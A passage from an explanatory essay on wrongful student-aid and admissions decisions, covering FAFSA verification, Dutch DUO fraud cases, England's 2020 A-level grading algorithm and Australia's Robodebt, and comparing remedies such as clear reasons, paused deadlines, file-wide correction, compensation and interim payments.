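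The studies disagree about income too. In Iowa, the gap was about 2 points for students whose families the formula expected to contribute nothing, and there was no gap above an expected contribution of $3,500. Gurantz and Tsai found no significant drop even among the poorest group. The Tennessee researchers ranked students by how likely they were to enrol, rather than by income alone. *FAFSA Verification Reduced Enrollment, Harmed Underrepresented Students Most* (DeBaun, 2021) reports that selection lowered enrolment by about 6 points in the bottom two-fifths of that ranking. The gap was 6.4 points for students who applied more than three months after the form opened, compared with 2.6 for those who applied in the first month. Late applicants have less time to find documents, but they may also be less sure that they want to go.

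### Verification and lost aid

Verification has a clearer effect on aid than on enrolment. In California, students selected for verification were 5 percentage points less likely to receive the state's main grant, which 42% of similar students received. Some had under-reported their income, so the check stopped a wrongful award. Others probably never finished the paperwork. The data don't separate the two groups, so we can't count the whole difference as wrongful refusals.

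It is also unclear how many students give up. According to Brookings, nearly 25% of Pell-eligible students selected for verification don't complete it. DeBaun describes a later federal estimate that verification makes students 7.2% less likely to receive a Pell Grant or subsidised loan. That estimate led the National College Attainment Network to lower its own figure sharply. The Brookings figure includes any student who didn't finish because they took a job instead, but that student hasn't necessarily lost anything through verification.

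A small average effect can hide large losses for some students. Gurantz and Tsai estimated that verification reduced the Pell Grant a student could expect by about $235. They cite research in which $1,000 of aid raised enrolment by 2 to 3 percentage points, so a $235 loss should lower it by only about half a percentage point. But more than 10% of students selected for verification lost $2,000 or more. If even some of those losses came from missing papers, verification seriously harmed a few students while having no noticeable effect on most.

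*The Effects of Losing Pell Grant Eligibility on Student Outcomes* (2024) suggests that the poorest students can depend heavily on grant money. It uses a regression discontinuity, which compares people on either side of a cut-off and so usually gives better causal evidence than matching. In the year they lost eligibility, students on the maximum grant were 26 percentage points less likely to stay in college than students with less aid. These students lost eligibility because they failed to meet academic progress rules, so the figure may not apply to someone refused over a missing tax form.

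Some aid officers think the burden is exaggerated. One with 27 years' experience commented under Ferguson's article that signing a worksheet and copying tax documents isn't difficult. That must be true for many families, but it is harder for a student whose parents don't file tax returns or won't cooperate, and some students fail verification because nobody tells them clearly that a document is missing. Colleges also pay for verification. In *Disproportionate Burden* (2020), Guzman-Alvarez and Page estimate that it cost them nearly $500 million in 2014. Gurantz and Tsai compare this with a separate estimate that verification saves taxpayers about $428 million.

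### Students accused of fraud

Disproving a fraud accusation is much harder for a student than finding a tax form. Under the Dutch rules, DUO only had to show that a student plausibly lived elsewhere, and the student then needed concrete evidence to the contrary. Erasmus Magazine's *DUO fraud investigators mostly catch students with migration background* describes Amir, who said he lived with his aunt and uncle. Investigators visited six times, always between nine and five, when he was studying or working. They then asked two neighbours, who said no student lived there.

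DUO reclaimed more than €2,000 from Amir and fined him €1,000. One neighbour signed a statement that she had misunderstood because of her poor Dutch, and his relatives confirmed that he lived with them. DUO rejected his objection, and a court and then a higher court rejected his appeal. We can't know for certain where Amir lived, but it is hard to think what other evidence he could have produced.

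Another student, Zahra, faced repayments and a fine of about €13,000. She said that investigators also questioned her employer, and that her manager then withdrew a contract offer. She won in court because one of the investigators was a trainee on a work placement, and in a second case she won several thousand euros for distress. She most wanted DUO to admit that it had investigated her badly, but neither ruling gave her that.

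### England's 2020 grades

In England, most university applicants hold offers that depend on their A-level grades. When the government cancelled the 2020 exams because of the pandemic, teachers submitted the grade they thought each student would have achieved. They also ranked the students in each subject. Ofqual's *Awarding GCSE, AS, A level, advanced extension awards and extended project qualifications* (2020), a report from the exams regulator, explains how a formula then worked out the grades:

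1. It took the school's past results in the subject.
2. It adjusted them if this year's students had done better or worse in earlier exams than previous students had.
3. It gave out the resulting set of grades in the order of the teachers' ranking.

Suppose a school's past results allow five A grades among its 20 chemistry students, but the teachers think eight students deserve one. The students ranked sixth, seventh and eighth get a B. The sixth may be a better chemist than anyone previously ranked sixth at that school, but the formula cannot take that into account. Like the student in the hostel with many fraudulent applications, she receives a result based largely on other people's records.

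The formula couldn't work for very small classes, so those students kept their teachers' grades, which were usually higher. This helped private schools, where about 8% of entries were in small groups, compared with 0.6% at sixth-form colleges. Ofqual's *Summer 2020 results analysis* (2020) shows that the share of entries awarded at least an A rose by 5.4 percentage points on 2019 at private schools and by 0.2 at sixth-form colleges. Ofqual's *Annex Q* (2020) reports that the formula cut top grades more for better-off students but lower grades more for poorer ones.

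Across all entries, the formula lowered 39.1% of the teachers' grades, left 58.7% unchanged and raised 2.2%. About two-thirds of students had at least one grade lowered.

Ofqual had a good reason to adjust the grades. Teachers had mostly predicted how students would do on a good day, and their grades would have raised the share of A*s from 7.7% to 13.9% in one year. Students with cautious teachers would also have lost out to those with generous ones. When Ofqual tested its formula on 2019 results, the formula put more than 90% of students within one grade of their real result in 51 of 55 subjects. But a B instead of an A counts as accurate in that test, and an applicant can lose a place over one grade.

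### The reversal and the lost places

Students received the calculated grades on 13 August. On 17 August, after widespread protests, Ofqual announced that everyone would get the higher of the two grades without having to appeal. Students also kept the 15,939 grades that the formula had raised.

Universities had spent those four days filling places. UCAS (2020), the UK's university admissions service, found that 160,000 students in England now had better grades. About 100,000 of them already had a place at their first choice. Of the other 60,000, about 15,000 now met the conditions of a first-choice offer they had lost, and nine in ten of those offers came from the universities with the highest entry grades.

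The government lifted its cap on student numbers, and Tes reported that the education secretary expected universities to be flexible. According to UCAS's *Students supported to return to preferred choices* (2020), 87% of the group of up to 15,000 had a place by 11 September at their first or second choice or on a course that UCAS considered comparable. That leaves up to about 2,000 people without such a place, although some of them had found a different one. The 87% also combines students who got their first choice back with those who settled for a second choice or comparable course, so it probably overstates how fully the wrong decisions were put right.

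The new grades corrected the record within days, but they did not add laboratory space or rooms in halls of residence for that September, so some students got their first choice only by waiting a year. UCAS later tried to estimate how many had to wait, but some students may have preferred to wait because of the pandemic, and others may have turned down a delayed place to keep the one they had found.

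### How Robodebt created debts

Robodebt was an Australian scheme that ran from 2015 to 2019 and reclaimed benefits, including student payments. These payments depend on income in each fortnight, but the tax office held only annual totals. The software divided a person's annual income by 26 and treated the result as their income for each fortnight. If that average exceeded the income they had reported, the government asked them to explain the difference, sometimes with payslips from years earlier. If they couldn't, the government could use the average to calculate a debt.

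A hypothetical student earns A$15,600 over a 12-week summer and claims nothing during that time. For the rest of the year, the student has no job and receives A$500 a fortnight. Under simplified rules, students can earn A$400 a fortnight before their payment falls, and lose 50 cents for each dollar above that.

| | What the student earned per fortnight | What averaging assumed |
|---|---|---|
| Summer (6 fortnights, no student payment) | A$2,600 | A$600 |
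| Rest of the year (20 fortnights on student payment) | A$0 | A$600 |
| Resulting overpayment for the year | A$0 | A$2,000 |

The software assumes that the student earned A$200 too much in each term-time fortnight, and so should have received A$100 less. Over 20 fortnights that makes a debt of A$2,000, although the student reported everything correctly. In general, with annual income *Y*, an allowance *f*, a reduction rate *t* and *n* fortnights on the payment, averaging produces a debt of

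*nt*(*Y*/26 − *f*)

for this student, whatever the real pattern of work. The method is right for someone who earns the same amount every fortnight, which few students do.

Averaging can also understate the debt of someone who did break the rules. If the student had claimed the payment all summer without reporting the wages, the true overpayment would be A$3,000, the whole payment for six fortnights. Averaging would put it at A$2,600, which is A$400 too low.

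Deanna Amato, who had received a student payment called Austudy, challenged one of these debts in court. The government had demanded more than A$2,700 and taken her tax refund. When it finally checked her actual fortnightly earnings, it found that she owed A$1.48. In November 2019 it conceded that an average alone could not establish the debt.

### The Robodebt inquiry and repayments

In July 2023, a Royal Commission, Australia's most powerful form of public inquiry, called Robodebt "crude and cruel" and "neither fair nor legal". It found that government lawyers had warned in 2014, before the scheme began, that the law did not allow debts based on averages. Human review of individual files would have helped some people, but the whole method needed to stop.

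The judge who approved the first settlement in 2021 said the government had unlawfully claimed about A$1.76 billion from some 433,000 people. About 381,000 of them had paid a total of A$751 million. The government cancelled the debts and paid most of the refunds in late 2020, then paid about A$112 million more in September 2022. Services Australia's *Robodebt class action settlement* describes the later payment as similar to the interest people could have earned. Interest on A$2,000 held for three years at 3% would be about A$180, which would do little to help a student who had left college because of the debt.

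The Royal Commission's report led to a second legal action. LSJ reported that, according to the claimants' lawyers, there was new evidence about senior officials' role in the scheme. On 23 June 2026 the Federal Court approved a further A$475 million, this time for the harm itself. Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement* says that the lawyers running the settlement expect to make fixed payments between October 2026 and March 2027. People who want an individual assessment will wait until at least mid-2028, which could be 12 years after they received the debt.

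They also had to register for compensation, although Australia had refunded debts even to people who had never complained. The Federal Court of Australia's *Notice of Proposed Settlement* (2025) told people to register by 6 March 2026 or receive no compensation, though the scheme later accepted registrations until 15 May. Someone who had moved house, or who couldn't face another official letter about Robodebt, may have missed out.

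### Offers sent by mistake

Correcting a wrongful award can also do harm. In 2021 the University of Kentucky emailed acceptances to about 500,000 school students for a programme that normally admits 35 to 40 a year. It corrected the mistake within about a day, and most recipients had never applied, so few can have lost much. Carnegie Mellon made a worse mistake in 2015, when it told about 800 applicants to a master's programme in computer science that they had been admitted, then rejected them hours later.

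Even that was quick enough to spare most people a practical loss. If a college takes three weeks to notice, some students will have turned down other offers, given notice at work or paid a deposit on a flat. Withdrawing the offer then leaves them with no place, whereas an accurate rejection would have left them with their second choice. The college should honour a late-discovered mistake if it can add the places, and otherwise help the students recover the offers they gave up. If a small course has 800 extra students, the college may only be able to help them recover those offers.

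### Who appeals

DUO found misuse in almost 10,000 cases from 2012, and Erasmus Magazine counted 1,463 lawsuits about the grant over a decade. Students won at least one in four. If they won exactly a quarter, the courts corrected about 370 decisions, or fewer than 4% of the misuse cases. Because DUO selected students unlawfully, the Dutch repayments go to everyone affected, so they don't show that the other 96% were innocent. But the unlawful selection affected people who never sued as much as those who did.

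Amir appealed as far as he could and still lost, so even a determined student can fail to correct a decision if the rules of evidence favour the agency. Other people never appeal. According to the judge's figures, nearly nine in ten people with a Robodebt paid at least part of it. Some probably assumed that the government's figures were right, and others may no longer have had the payslips to prove otherwise.

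The people who appeal aren't necessarily those with the best case. When the 2020 A-level results came out, Wonkhe (2020) warned that better-off families and successful schools would gain most from appeals, because they could write better ones and afford the fees if they lost. The results were reversed before this prediction could be tested, but it still seems likely, since a school with spare staff can spend more time on each appeal.

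Appeals can also succeed without changing anything for the next person. From 2017, members of the Australian tribunal that heard benefit appeals ruled that averages couldn't prove a debt. The government accepted the results in those cases but kept sending debt notices to other people for more than two years. An agency that loses an appeal should have to check other files for the same fault and correct it.

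### Comparing the remedies

| Remedy | What it does best | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Notice with specific reasons | Lets the student spot a wrong fact | The student still needs time and proof |
| Payment while a dispute is open | Keeps the student enrolled and housed | A debt if the student loses |
| Longer deadlines | Prevents the loss of a whole award over late papers | No money in the meantime |
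| Correction of every affected file | Reaches people who never complained | Places and years already lost |
| Compensation | Covers interest, lost earnings and distress | Usually comes too late to save the course |

Giving specific reasons is the cheapest of these. A letter that says "your application does not meet our requirements" gives the student nothing to check. If it says that the college recorded the parents' income as $64,000, a student whose parents earned $46,000 can see that someone swapped two digits. If the Robodebt letter had listed the income assumed for each fortnight, the summer worker would have seen wages for 20 fortnights after the job had ended.

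Deadlines should pause while the agency has the file. If a student has 60 days to send documents and the college takes 25 days to say that one is missing, the student should get those 25 days back. This costs very little, and it matters most to the late applicants who had the largest enrolment gap in Tennessee.

When a fault is in the software, correcting every file is much better than waiting for complaints, and often takes less staff time. Suppose a faulty rule leaves 5,000 students underpaid and each appeal takes an hour of staff time. If a tenth of them appeal, the college spends 500 hours and 4,500 students remain underpaid. Rerunning the files might take a programmer a week. Whoever corrects the files also has to tell people what has changed. The US Department of Education failed to do this for more than 500,000 students after its 2024–25 FAFSA errors.

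Compensation should be the last remedy because it is the least effective, but an institution that never pays it has less reason to act quickly. It should cover the consequences of the mistake as well as the missing money, and go automatically to every affected person the institution can identify. It should not reduce the person's other support. Australia is legislating to exempt the new Robodebt payments from income tests and tax, according to the Department of Social Services' *Robodebt compensation payments to be exempt from tax*.

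### Does paying during a dispute reward fraud?

If a college paid everyone who disputed a refusal while it decided the case, fraudsters would dispute every refusal in order to collect the money. Suppose 20 genuine students and five fraudsters dispute a refusal, and the college pays each of them $1,000 while it decides. If waiting would do $1,500 of harm to each genuine student, the payments prevent $30,000 of harm and lose $5,000 to fraud. If another 80 fraudsters then hear about the payments and file disputes, the college loses $85,000 to fraud to prevent the same $30,000 of harm.

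If an identity check before payment passes 95% of genuine students and 5% of fraudsters, 19 of the 20 genuine students and about four of the 85 fraudsters get the money. The college loses roughly $4,000 and prevents $28,500 of harm. A genuine student who fails a camera check needs another way to prove who they are, such as a visit to the aid office.

Wrong decisions also harm victims of identity theft. *California woman enrolled in college by scammers using AI* (Lurye, 2025) describes how Heather Brady found a loan of more than $9,000 in her name for a course she had never taken. Wayne Chaw's impostor collected a $1,395 grant, so Chaw owed nothing, but he spent five hours on hold trying to report the fraud. Colleges should therefore make interim payments from grants rather than loans, so that a mistaken payment doesn't leave a victim of identity theft in debt.

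It can also reduce the cash at risk. If the college lets the student attend without paying fees until the dispute ends, a fraudster gains nothing from that part of the help. Only rent, food and travel then need immediate payment, and the college can pay for those every two weeks once it has confirmed attendance, or spoken to the student live if the course is online.

Many disputes aren't about the student's identity. When a college knows who the student is but disagrees about the parents' income, organised fraud isn't a realistic worry. If the student turns out to be wrong, the college can recover the money gradually from later grants. If the dispute is about repaying an old grant, the agency can stop collecting until it has decided, because the student has already had the money and a few months' delay costs the agency very little.
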